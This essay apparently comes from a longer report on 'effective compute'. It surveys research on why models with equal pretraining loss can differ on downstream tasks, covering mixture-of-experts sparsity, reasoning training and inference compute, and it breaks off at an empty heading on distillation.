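Two models with the same training data, architecture and loss can still differ in how well they adapt to other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until the loss was close to it. They tested what the models had learned by training a simple classifier on the models' internal representations.

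In one experiment, researchers trained two 235-million-parameter transformers on text generated from a random grammar. They trained one normally and gave the other an extra objective meant to make it worse at later tasks without raising its loss.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
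| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories in a sentence. In the last row, the classifier received the correct probabilities for every hidden word instead of a trained model's internal representations. These probabilities give the lowest possible loss, but the classifier did worse with them than with the representations from either transformer.

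Ordinary training choices also changed task performance when the loss stayed almost the same. Larger models gave the classifier better results than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the text, and accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Many parameter settings give the same minimal loss, and ordinary training tends towards the flatter ones, which worked better on the tasks. In a simplified setting, they prove that the flattest solution is also the one that learns the useful features.

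It is unclear how much this matters for language models today. Two models that both reach the lowest possible loss assign the same probabilities to the hidden words, so they would do equally well on a test of filling in similar blanks. Their performance differs only when someone trains a classifier on their internal representations or fine-tunes them. This difference therefore doesn't contradict the results of Du and colleagues, who tested models by prompting them. Models trained on real text are also much further from the lowest possible loss.

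Still, almost every model people use has had some post-training. Two base models with equal loss could respond differently to the same post-training, and measuring their loss beforehand would not reveal this. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such differences between models with different architectures after fine-tuning.

### What the successful comparisons had in common

The table sorts the main experiments by what they held fixed.

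| Experiment | Held fixed | Changed | Did equal loss go with equal task performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Data, tokeniser, architecture | Size, amount of training | Yes, on each of 12 tests |
| Gadre and colleagues | Data, tokeniser | Size, amount of training | Closely for the average of 17 tasks, less clearly for single tasks |
| Qin and colleagues | Source of the documents, architecture | Size, repetition, paraphrasing | Yes, on each task |
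| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Data, tokeniser | Architecture | Nearly |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Architecture, tokeniser | Data | No |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Architecture, tokeniser | Data | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Data, type of architecture | Training method, size | No, for a classifier trained on the models' representations |

In every case where the relation held, researchers had trained the models on the same data or reworked versions of it, and tested them without fine-tuning. Most of the models were also small. The largest, from Du and colleagues, had 32 billion parameters and took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

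A developer who compares two optimisers on the same data can probably use either definition of effective compute and get a similar answer. The answers usually differ when someone compares a new model with a reference family from several years earlier, because the new model's developer will have chosen different data. Better data is one of the main ways recipes improve, so the two definitions are likely to disagree in the comparisons people use to measure progress.

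### Choosing a better validation text

Models need to be measured on the same text for their losses to be comparable, but this doesn't ensure that equal loss means equal performance on tasks. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses on different training collections aren't comparable, and suggest measuring every model on one public validation set, with a correction for the tokeniser. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did measure all their models on the same text, and the models trained on different data still fell on different curves. Using C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu as the validation text didn't remove the differences.

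Loss on a broader range of text doesn't necessarily predict task performance either. Averaged over five validation texts, the Mamba model trained on The Pile has a loss of 3.41 and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has 3.63. Yet the FineWeb-Edu model has the lower average loss on the answers to five tasks, 3.88 against 4.70. One of the five validation texts was The Pile, where the model trained on it had a large advantage.

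Loss matches task performance better when the text is chosen to suit the task. In the first table, loss on C4 text ranks the three models in the same order as HellaSwag. Loss on FineWeb-Edu text identifies the best model on MMLU, though it can't distinguish between the other two. But loss on a single text can't match both tasks' rankings, because the C4 model is best on HellaSwag and worst on MMLU. A researcher who wants to match both has to use two texts and report two effective compute figures.

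The loss that best tracks performance on a task may be the loss on the correct answers to its questions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues plotted error rates against this loss and found that, for each task, models from all six training collections fell roughly on one trend. They conclude that training data affect accuracy mainly through this loss. On some tasks, the trend was less clear for models with high losses. Bhagia and colleagues and van Adrichem and colleagues also had less success with this kind of loss.

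If the trend held exactly, so that the loss on correct answers determined the benchmark score, matching models on that loss would give the same effective compute as matching them on the score. This follows from the proof at the start of this section, which works for loss on any text, including a benchmark's answers. The two measures would agree only because the researcher had used the benchmark's answers as the validation text.

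If a validation set mixes web text and benchmark answers, the compute-equivalent gain falls between the gains on each. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the reference family's loss by 0.17 nats on web text and by 0.30 nats on the answers. A new model has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on the web text and 3 on the answers, so its loss is 0.17 nats lower on the web text and about 0.14 nats lower on the answers than that of a reference model with the same compute. If the validation loss gives equal weight to both, the gain is about 4.6. With 90% of the weight on the answers, it is about 3.2.

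Measuring loss on the answers to task questions keeps the fine-grained detail that makes loss useful for small models. But as with matching on task performance, the result depends on which questions are chosen, and the answers may have leaked into the training data.

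## Mixture-of-experts models: lower loss without equal gains in reasoning

When trained with the same compute, a mixture-of-experts model usually reaches a lower loss than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Its loss-matched effective compute is therefore higher and keeps rising as developers add experts. Scores on factual questions tend to rise as well, but scores on mathematics and coding tests can level off or fall. Researchers disagree about how general this problem is, and the largest models trained on the most data show little sign of it.

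### How routing works

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of the single one. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) describe what happens to a token, represented by a list of numbers x:

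1. A small learned network, the router, computes a score sᵢ for each expert.
2. The router picks the k experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k routing.
3. It turns those k scores into weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the chosen experts.
4. Only the chosen experts process the token, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of their results, y = Σ gᵢ × Expertᵢ(x).

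The next layer has its own router and experts. Developers train the routers together with the rest of the model. A router may send most tokens to the same few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

A model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores. Its active parameters are those it uses for a single token, including the chosen experts, any shared expert, attention and the router, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. Sparsity is the share of experts that a token doesn't use, so a layer that picks 2 of 64 experts has a sparsity of 97%. Current models can be very sparse. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 512 experts per layer and uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

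Adding experts takes almost no extra compute because each token still uses the same number of them. Only the router's computation grows, since it has to score more experts. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) estimate that training takes 6 operations per token for each active expert parameter and 14 for each router parameter. Take a layer that represents each token by 2,048 numbers and picks two experts of 50 million parameters each. The two experts require about 600 million operations per token. If the developer goes from 8 experts to 256, the layer's stored expert parameters grow from 0.4 billion to 13 billion, but the router's computation grows only from 0.2 million to 7 million operations per token, or about 1% of the total.

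This is why N in the formula 6ND counts only the active parameters. The formula leaves out the memory needed to store the experts and the time processors spend exchanging data, both of which can be large.

### What experts can and can't replace

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) asked whether extra experts can replace width, the number of values a model uses to represent each token. They studied a small reasoning problem in which the model receives a list of a graph's connections and has to decide whether a path of length two joins two fixed points, which is true if some third point connects to both.

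For a transformer with one layer, they prove that solving every such problem requires

m × H ≥ c × |V| / log N

where m is the width, H the number of attention heads, |V| the number of points in the graph, N the length of the input and c a constant. The number of experts doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof compares the problem to a conversation between two people. One knows which points connect to the start, and the other knows which connect to the destination. They have to find out whether their lists overlap. In the worst case, the information they must exchange grows in proportion to the number of points. In the transformer, attention has to combine the two lists, but it can pass on only m × H numbers of limited precision. The experts process attention's output, so they can't recover anything it left out.

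A dense transformer with one head and width |V| can solve the problem. A mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameters and K experts has to be narrower by a factor of about √K, so with enough experts it becomes too narrow to solve it. A dense model of that smaller width would fail too, so the theorem shows only that adding experts doesn't make up for missing width, not that it is harmful. The theorem also covers only a single layer, while real models have dozens.

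For memorisation, by contrast, a mixture-of-experts model can use far fewer parameters per token than a dense model. A dense model needs roughly n parameters to memorise n random sequences with arbitrary yes-or-no labels, because there are 2ⁿ ways to label them, and it uses all of those parameters for every token. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a mixture-of-experts model of width m can divide the sequences among K experts and use only about n/K + Km parameters per token, although it still stores about n in total. With 100 million sequences, a width of 10,000 and 100 experts, that is about 2 million active parameters instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

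Two experiments with small models found that extra experts helped memorization more than reasoning. In one, Jelassi and colleagues trained models on phone books with 100,000 to 3 million invented names and numbers, and recorded the largest book from which each model could recite at least 90% of the numbers. The size of that book depended on the model's total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. In the other, models had to find the shortest path between two points in unfamiliar graphs with 50 points. Accuracy depended on active parameters, and extra experts helped little.

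### Dense and sparse models at equal perplexity

Jelassi and colleagues then trained ordinary language models on about 63 billion tokens each. They trained one group on educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematical text. Most of the mixture-of-experts models had 8 to 64 experts per layer, and all of them used two at a time. The tests covered world knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

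When mixture-of-experts and dense models had the same total parameters, they scored about the same on world knowledge, but the dense models did better on common sense and mathematics. This comparison is weak evidence about effective compute, because a dense model takes far more compute to train than a mixture-of-experts model with the same total parameters.

The comparison at equal perplexity is more useful here because equal perplexity means equal loss. Jelassi and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text from each group's own training mixture. At the same perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models beat the dense ones on world knowledge and did about equally well on common sense and mathematics. If loss alone determined the scores, the two types would have scored about the same on all three. Relative to a dense reference family, the mixture-of-experts models therefore have more effective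 compute when it is defined by world knowledge than when it is defined by loss, and about the same amount when it is defined by reasoning as by loss.

Jelassi and colleagues also found a sign that the mixture-of-experts models relied more on memory in mathematics. They compared accuracy on problems from the training data and on similar new problems. Above about 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for the mixture-of-experts models, though both types of model had seen each training problem only once.

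### When extra experts make mathematics worse

Nakamura and colleagues found a less favourable result for reasoning. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, with k experts processing each token and k ranging from 2 to 16. Each model was trained on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical. Because the number of tokens was fixed, adding experts without changing the width or k left training compute almost unchanged.

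Loss on training and held-out text fell as the number of experts grew. Results on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and on HellaSwag also improved. On GSM8K and a harder variant called GSM-Plus, the loss on the correct answers fell at first and then rose, and accuracy on GSM8K could decline too. Models with more active parameters reached a better result before this happened. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics.

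The best number of experts depended on the amount of active compute. Higher sparsity improved performance on both mathematics and factual recall in models with few active parameters, but as active parameters increased, denser models began to do better at mathematics.

The training data contained GSM8K's own training problems and many synthetic problems based on them, which may have caused the pattern. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the models without most of this material, and the pattern still appeared before post-training. They also found that changes to the learning rate and to the model's starting values could produce similar gaps between loss and reasoning, so sparsity is one cause among several.

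Two common ways to improve reasoning after pretraining raised accuracy, but scores still fell once the models had too many experts. The first was reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem and rewards the better ones. The second was majority voting, in which the model answers each problem 128 times and the most common answer counts. Letting a trained top-2 model use more experts per token at test time gave no lasting improvement.

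Results on code were similar to those on mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues trained new models on 95 billion tokens of Python and 30 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Above a certain number of active parameters, the sparser models wrote fewer correct programs despite their lower pretraining loss.

Training loss and benchmark scores also diverge in a different kind of sparse model. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) reports tests of image-and-text models with "null experts", which do no computation. Sending some tokens to null experts frees compute for other tokens. As the share of null experts rose, training loss kept falling, but the average score on ten benchmarks peaked and then dropped.

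### Why the two papers differ

Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a reasoning test and Nakamura and colleagues classify it as a memorisation test, which makes their findings on reasoning seem to conflict more than they do. Both find that loss predicts scores on everyday common sense whether or not the model is sparse. They disagree about mathematics, where Nakamura and colleagues find that denser models do better at equal loss and Jelassi and colleagues find no clear difference.

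The two studies also differ on factual questions. Nakamura and colleagues found that errors on TriviaQA followed pretraining loss and hardly depended on sparsity, whereas Jelassi and colleagues found a clear advantage for sparse models at equal perplexity. The training data used by Jelassi and colleagues may have favoured memorisation, because it contained three copies of Wikipedia and of the training questions for TriviaQA and several other tests.

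Training data could explain part of the difference in mathematics too. Jelassi and colleagues measured the perplexity of their mathematics models on mathematical text, so equal perplexity meant roughly equal skill at predicting mathematics. Most of the text that Nakamura and colleagues used was not mathematical. Experts that store facts can lower the average loss on such a mixture without helping with word problems. This explains how models with equal loss can differ at mathematics, but not why adding experts makes a model worse at it.

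The amount of data per parameter is a better explanation for the decline. Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematical accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, which for 125 billion tokens is about 6 billion parameters. By a rough calculation from their published dimensions, their model with a width of 2,048 and 128 experts has about 52 billion parameters, or only 2.4 tokens per parameter. Each expert is then trained on few examples of any one kind of problem. Jelassi and colleagues report that their largest models have 2.1 billion parameters, so even those had about 30 tokens per parameter. If the same peak applies to these models, they had not reached the point where adding experts lowers accuracy.

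The range of sparsity probably matters less, because the sparsest models in both papers used 2 of 256 experts. But Jelassi and colleagues built their sparsest models at the smallest width, and Nakamura and colleagues saw the decline mainly in models with many active parameters. A direct test would be to train larger versions of the mathematics models in *Mixture of Parrots* with far fewer tokens per parameter.

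### What this does to effective compute

Neither paper converts its results into effective compute, but an invented example shows how far effective compute defined by loss can differ from effective compute defined by task performance. Suppose the reference family is dense and follows the invented loss curve from the section on pretraining loss. A reference model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 30% on both a trivia test and a mathematics test, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points to both scores. A developer trains two mixture-of-experts models with 10²² FLOP each. The two models have the same number of active parameters but different numbers of experts.

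| Model | Loss | Gain on loss | Trivia score | Gain on trivia | Mathematics score | Gain on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reference | 2.300 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 30% | 1 |
| 16 experts | 2.180 | 4.4 | 44% | 5.0 | 41% | 3.5 |
| 128 experts | 2.125 | 10 | 54% | 16 | 37% | 2.2 |

Going from 16 to 128 experts more than doubles effective compute when it is matched on loss and triples it when matched on trivia, but cuts it by more than a third when matched on mathematics. A developer who wanted a mathematics assistant would therefore pick 16 experts, even though 128 gives lower loss.

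The falling mathematics figure is based on the results of Nakamura and colleagues. Under the results of Jelassi and colleagues, the gain on mathematics would be about 4.4 and then 10, the same as on loss. The trivia figures are based on Jelassi and colleagues, and would stay closer to the gain on loss under the results of Nakamura and colleagues.

### A gain predicted from loss that held up on tasks

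The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), by Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Ant Group. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure "efficiency leverage", their name for the loss-matched compute-equivalent gain over a dense reference family.

They found that the gain increases with sparsity and with the training budget, and that experts of intermediate size work best. Their formula is

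gain = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), with α = a + d log C

Â is the share of active experts, adjusted so that the gain levels off at extreme sparsity. G measures how small the experts are, C is training compute, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since Â is below 1 and the exponent is negative, activating a smaller share of the experts increases the gain.

For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the formula predicted a gain of more than 7. Tian and colleagues tested this by training a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a sparse model with 17.5 billion on the same trillion tokens. Only 0.85 billion of the sparse model's parameters were active for each token, so training it took about a seventh of the compute. The models' final losses differed by less than 0.01 nats, and the sparse model averaged slightly higher over 34 tests, at 45.5 against 44.0. Based on the average score, the task-matched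 gain was therefore at least as large as the loss-matched one.

Individual tests varied much more than the average.

| Test | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 41.0 | 44.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 48.0 | 35.7 |

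The sparse model's gain over the dense model was more than 7 on benchmarks where it scored higher and less than 7 where it scored lower. The results on MATH and MBPP count against the idea that sparse models are generally worse at mathematics and code. On BBH, however, the sparse model scored 12 points lower, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Its largest lead was 16 points on HumanEval-Plus, but that figure is suspect. HumanEval-Plus applies stricter checks to the same problems as HumanEval, yet both models scored higher on it, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed.

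This comparison covers only one pair of models, so some of the differences may come from the particular training runs. Still, the sparse model had 57 training tokens per total parameter, well above the level at which Nakamura and colleagues found that performance on mathematics got worse.

### Reading comprehension and longer answers

Abnar and colleagues tested smaller budgets, and their results fall between the two positions. They trained models with 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and sparsity from 0 to 98%. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, as long as their total size could grow. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirms this with new training runs. The best sparse models also had fewer active parameters than the best dense ones, which left compute to train them on more tokens.

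On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, the models' scores depended on loss and not on sparsity. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, where models answer questions about a given passage, denser models did better at equal loss. RACE, in the table above, was an exception, with the sparse model doing slightly better.

Abnar and colleagues suspect that sparse mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models at reading tasks because they spend less computation on each token when they answer. If so, writing out more steps should help the sparse models more. In their tests, chain-of-thought prompting did help mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

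That need not conflict with the finding that majority voting didn't remove the decline in mathematics, because the two methods add computation in different ways. In a longer chain of reasoning, later steps can build on earlier ones, whereas majority voting picks the most common answer from separate attempts at the same problem. Voting helps only if the model already reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

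Researchers have also disabled parts of trained models to see which abilities suffer. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, switching off units inside each expert quickly lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH, while scores on HellaSwag and a science test held up until 95% of the units were off, according to *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026). *MoE Pathfinder* (2025) reports that removing whole experts from Mixtral lowered scores most on tests of knowledge and language understanding such as MMLU.

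These results fit the idea that knowledge depends on stored parameters and reasoning on active ones. But the test format could also explain part of the difference. GSM8K and BBH require long written answers, in which one bad token can make the rest of the answer wrong, while the other tests only require choosing an option.

### Does more data remove the gap?

Nakamura and colleagues expect larger training sets to make sparser models more attractive, even for reasoning. The largest comparison with a suitable dense model supports this. Alibaba's Qwen team trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The larger sparse model has 235 billion parameters, so it saw about 150 tokens per total parameter. It uses 22 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion for the largest dense model, so training it took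 about 30% less compute.

Before post-training, the sparse model scored 72% on MATH and the dense one 62%. The sparse model also led by 88% to 84% on MMLU and narrowly on BBH and GSM8K. The dense model led by 2 points on the science test GPQA and by 1 on a test of programming in several languages. The sparse model's compute-equivalent gain over the dense one is therefore above 1.45 on most of these tests and probably a little below 1.45 on the two where the dense model led. But the sparse model also has 94 layers to the dense model's 64, and the report doesn't give either model's loss, so these results can't show whether the dense model would score higher at mathematics if the losses were equal.

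Sparse models have since grown further. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a family of models designed for reasoning, with up to a trillion total parameters, and reports up to 7 times the active-compute efficiency of dense models. A developer can build a strong reasoning model with very sparse layers, but comparing it with a dense model trained on the same data at that scale would be extremely expensive.

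The additional data has to be new text, however. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how often the same text was repeated. Their models had 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and up to 8.5 billion in total. Small dense models could be trained on the same text about 8 times with little harm, but mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at 4 repetitions. At 32 repetitions, the dense models had the lower loss, so the loss-matched gain from sparsity fell below 1.

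The damage depended on total parameters, not active ones. Jha and colleagues think this is because the assignment of tokens to experts stabilizes early in training, so each expert trains repeatedly on the same small set of examples. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, kept sparse models ahead even at 64 repetitions, though no method fully matched training on new text.

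Theory had suggested a smaller penalty for adding experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves an upper limit on prediction error in which this penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. The proof assumes independent examples and a restricted class of models, so it doesn't cover text that a model sees many times.

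Repetition may also have contributed to Nakamura and colleagues' programming results, because their training data included the Python code four times. It is a poor explanation for the decline in mathematics, because they drew most of the mathematical text from collections about twice as large as they needed.

More new data probably removes much of the decline in mathematics, but it doesn't ensure that every ability improves equally. Nakamura and colleagues found that, even at the same number of tokens per parameter, models using more experts per token were better at reasoning. After a trillion tokens, the sparse model of Tian and colleagues matched the dense one on loss and beat it on MATH, but still trailed it on BBH.

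## Reasoning training and distillation

Reasoning training can greatly raise a model's scores in mathematics and programming while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse. Loss-matched effective compute then captures little or none of this improvement. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can make the new model look extremely efficient because most of the compute behind it went into the other model.

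### Why scores can rise without a fall in loss

In reasoning training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics or programming tasks with tests. It writes out its reasoning before answering, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on how well the model predicts web pages.

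Pretraining, by contrast, teaches a model to imitate good and bad text alike. Suppose 5% of the solutions in the training text are careful, and the other 95% jump to an answer. The careful solutions are right 90% of the time, and the others are right 10% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly writes careful solutions 5% of the time, so it gets 14% of problems right. If reinforcement learning raises the share of careful solutions to 95%, accuracy rises to 86%, although the model has learned no new mathematics.

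The model now predicts the original text slightly worse. Its average loss at the point where a solution becomes either careful or hasty rises from 0.20 to 2.85 nats, because it assigns a high probability to careful solutions, while most solutions in the text are hasty. Averaged over a 500-token solution, the increase is only about 0.005 nats per token. The loss could not have fallen, because it was already at its minimum.

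*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GSM8K, where only 5% of the training solutions included long reasoning. Accuracy levelled off with more next-token training. Reinforcement learning quickly raised accuracy above that level, as the model began to write long solutions consistently.

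Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning works only if the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that it improved performance on problems the base model often solved and worsened performance on those the base model rarely solved. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained on chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it also raised the probability of correct moves that had been nearly absent. The dispute matters little for loss-matched effective compute, since even a completely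 new skill barely changes the loss on text that rarely requires it.

Post-training often raises the loss by much more than in the invented example. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well models predict a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. By a rough calculation from their figures, post-training raised the loss of Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, from 2.61 to 3.20 bits per token. The higher loss falls between those of the Llama 3.2 base models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, whose tokens are almost the same average length as Seed-OSS's.

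Yuan and colleagues attribute the largest increases in loss to advanced reinforcement learning, but other kinds of post-training also raise it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 when Meta turned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model into a chat assistant. *RL's Razor* (2025) even argues that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on worked examples. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between perplexity and task accuracy among post-trained models.

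*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes an exception, in which the checkable problem is to predict the next token of ordinary text and the model reasons before it answers. A measure based on next-token prediction can detect gains from that kind of training.

### The gain from early reasoning models

When effective compute is defined by task performance, reasoning training gives a large gain on many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. For their reference curve, they fitted a sigmoid to OpenAI's GPT models.

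The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and roughly 10 on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of AIME. Estimates of the gain from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. With up to 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the mock AIME was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond.

Reasoning training hardly improved performance on some tasks, so its compute-equivalent gain on them is close to 1. Among benchmarks with scores for suitable pairs of models, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. OpenAI also reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing.

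Ho and Berg suggest that developers find it easier to train models on tasks with checkable answers, and that weak image processing may limit performance on photographs. They aren't confident in this explanation, because reasoning models improved on another visual benchmark.

The figure of 10 is also rough. Ho and Berg had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from, and they had few reference models. As in the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, the better recipes of the later GPT models probably make the gain look too small. For the largest gains, there may not even be enough text for the implied pretraining run.

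### Recall and mathematics

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest chat model at the time and didn't reason before answering. The small reasoning model o3-mini came out around the same time. The table gives their scores in percent, with o3-mini at its high effort setting. The first four rows come from OpenAI's *simple-evals* and the others from its *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025).

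| Test | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 13.8 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 90.8 | 86.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 69.5 | 77.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 87.1 | 97.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (programming) | 32.6 | 10.8 |

If scores on each test rise with compute, GPT-4.5 has more effective compute than o3-mini when measured by SimpleQA, but less when measured by AIME. Even the two programming tests give different orderings of the two models.

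The models differ in size as well as in reasoning training. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o are a closer pair, because o1 probably started from GPT-4o. On MATH, o1 scored 96.4% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 75.9%, though OpenAI tested o1 on a newer set of similar problems. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, they scored 42.6% and 40.1%. Reasoning training therefore seems to have added about 20 points in mathematics and only 2 or 3 in factual recall.

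Models from 2026 show the same contrast with thinking on and off. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the larger Metis-1.6 model scored 67.5% on AIME 2026 with thinking and 6.7% without. On SimpleQA Verified, a factual test, it scored 3.8% with thinking and 4.0% without, though scores so close to zero are weak evidence about recall. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a small Qwen model got 72% of its AIME attempts right with thinking and 19% without, while a larger Qwen model without thinking got only 22.5% right.

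Reasoning can help with mathematics because a model can derive the answer from information it has already stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) explains why many facts can't be derived this way. A model might infer roughly when someone founded a company, but to give the exact year it must have stored about 9 bits of information. The number of such facts a model can store grows with its parameter count, so a small model remains poor at recall however long it reasons.

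### Which compute to count

Ho and Berg measure the gain relative to the base model's training compute, which leaves out reinforcement learning. They think reinforcement learning probably added less than 20% to the compute of early reasoning models, so including it would lower o1's gain from 9 to no less than 7.5. But reinforcement learning runs have grown quickly. Redwood Research guesses in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that the run for o3 took about as much processor time as pretraining GPT-4. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, a gain of 10 relative to the base model's compute would be a gain of only 5 relative to all training compute.

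However, processor time isn't the same as FLOP, because reinforcement learning usually keeps processors less busy. A compute-equivalent gain should count the operations in both stages, and a cost comparison should use processor time.

The compute a model uses to answer is harder to account for. In OpenAI's results, o3-mini scores 67.6% on GPQA at low effort, 74.9% at medium and 77.2% at high. GPT-4.5 scores 69.5%, so by this measure o3-mini has less effective compute than GPT-4.5 at low effort and more at medium effort, even though o3-mini's training compute is the same in both cases. On SimpleQA, going from low to medium effort raises o3-mini's score by less than half a point.

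Ho and Berg tried to separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10 would split into two factors of about 3.2. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers. The comparison also doesn't measure what longer thinking would have done for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic hadn't trained to use it.

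In a discussion of MIRI's estimate of progress, one participant objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. Someone replied that such an estimate should count better training methods, just as it should count the switch to transformers, but that comparing models with very different inference compute might be unfair. I think both points in the reply are right, so a fair comparison should include the benefit of reasoning training and state how many tokens each model used.

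Reasoning training can greatly increase inference compute. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and writes 500 tokens per answer. Reasoning training gives it a gain of 10 but makes its answers 15 times as long, within the 10- to 20-fold range that Ho and Berg report for extended thinking. Using another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining instead would produce a model with about 316 billion parameters and short answers. At two operations per parameter per token, the reasoning model needs 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP more per answer than the larger model. After about 7.6 billion answers, the extra inference compute equals the compute saved in training.

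Reasoning training and inference compute also improve scores at different rates. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares OpenAI's reasoning models and concludes that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would then raise scores by half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

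A fixed token budget isn't always the fairest rule, since a model needs more tokens to write a large program than to answer a trivia question. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that increased spending should count as inference scaling only if it rises relative to a human's cost for the same task. On a fixed benchmark, the two rules are nearly equivalent. To compare across short and long tasks, researchers could set each task's budget as a fraction of what a person would charge.

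### Distillation and the teacher's compute

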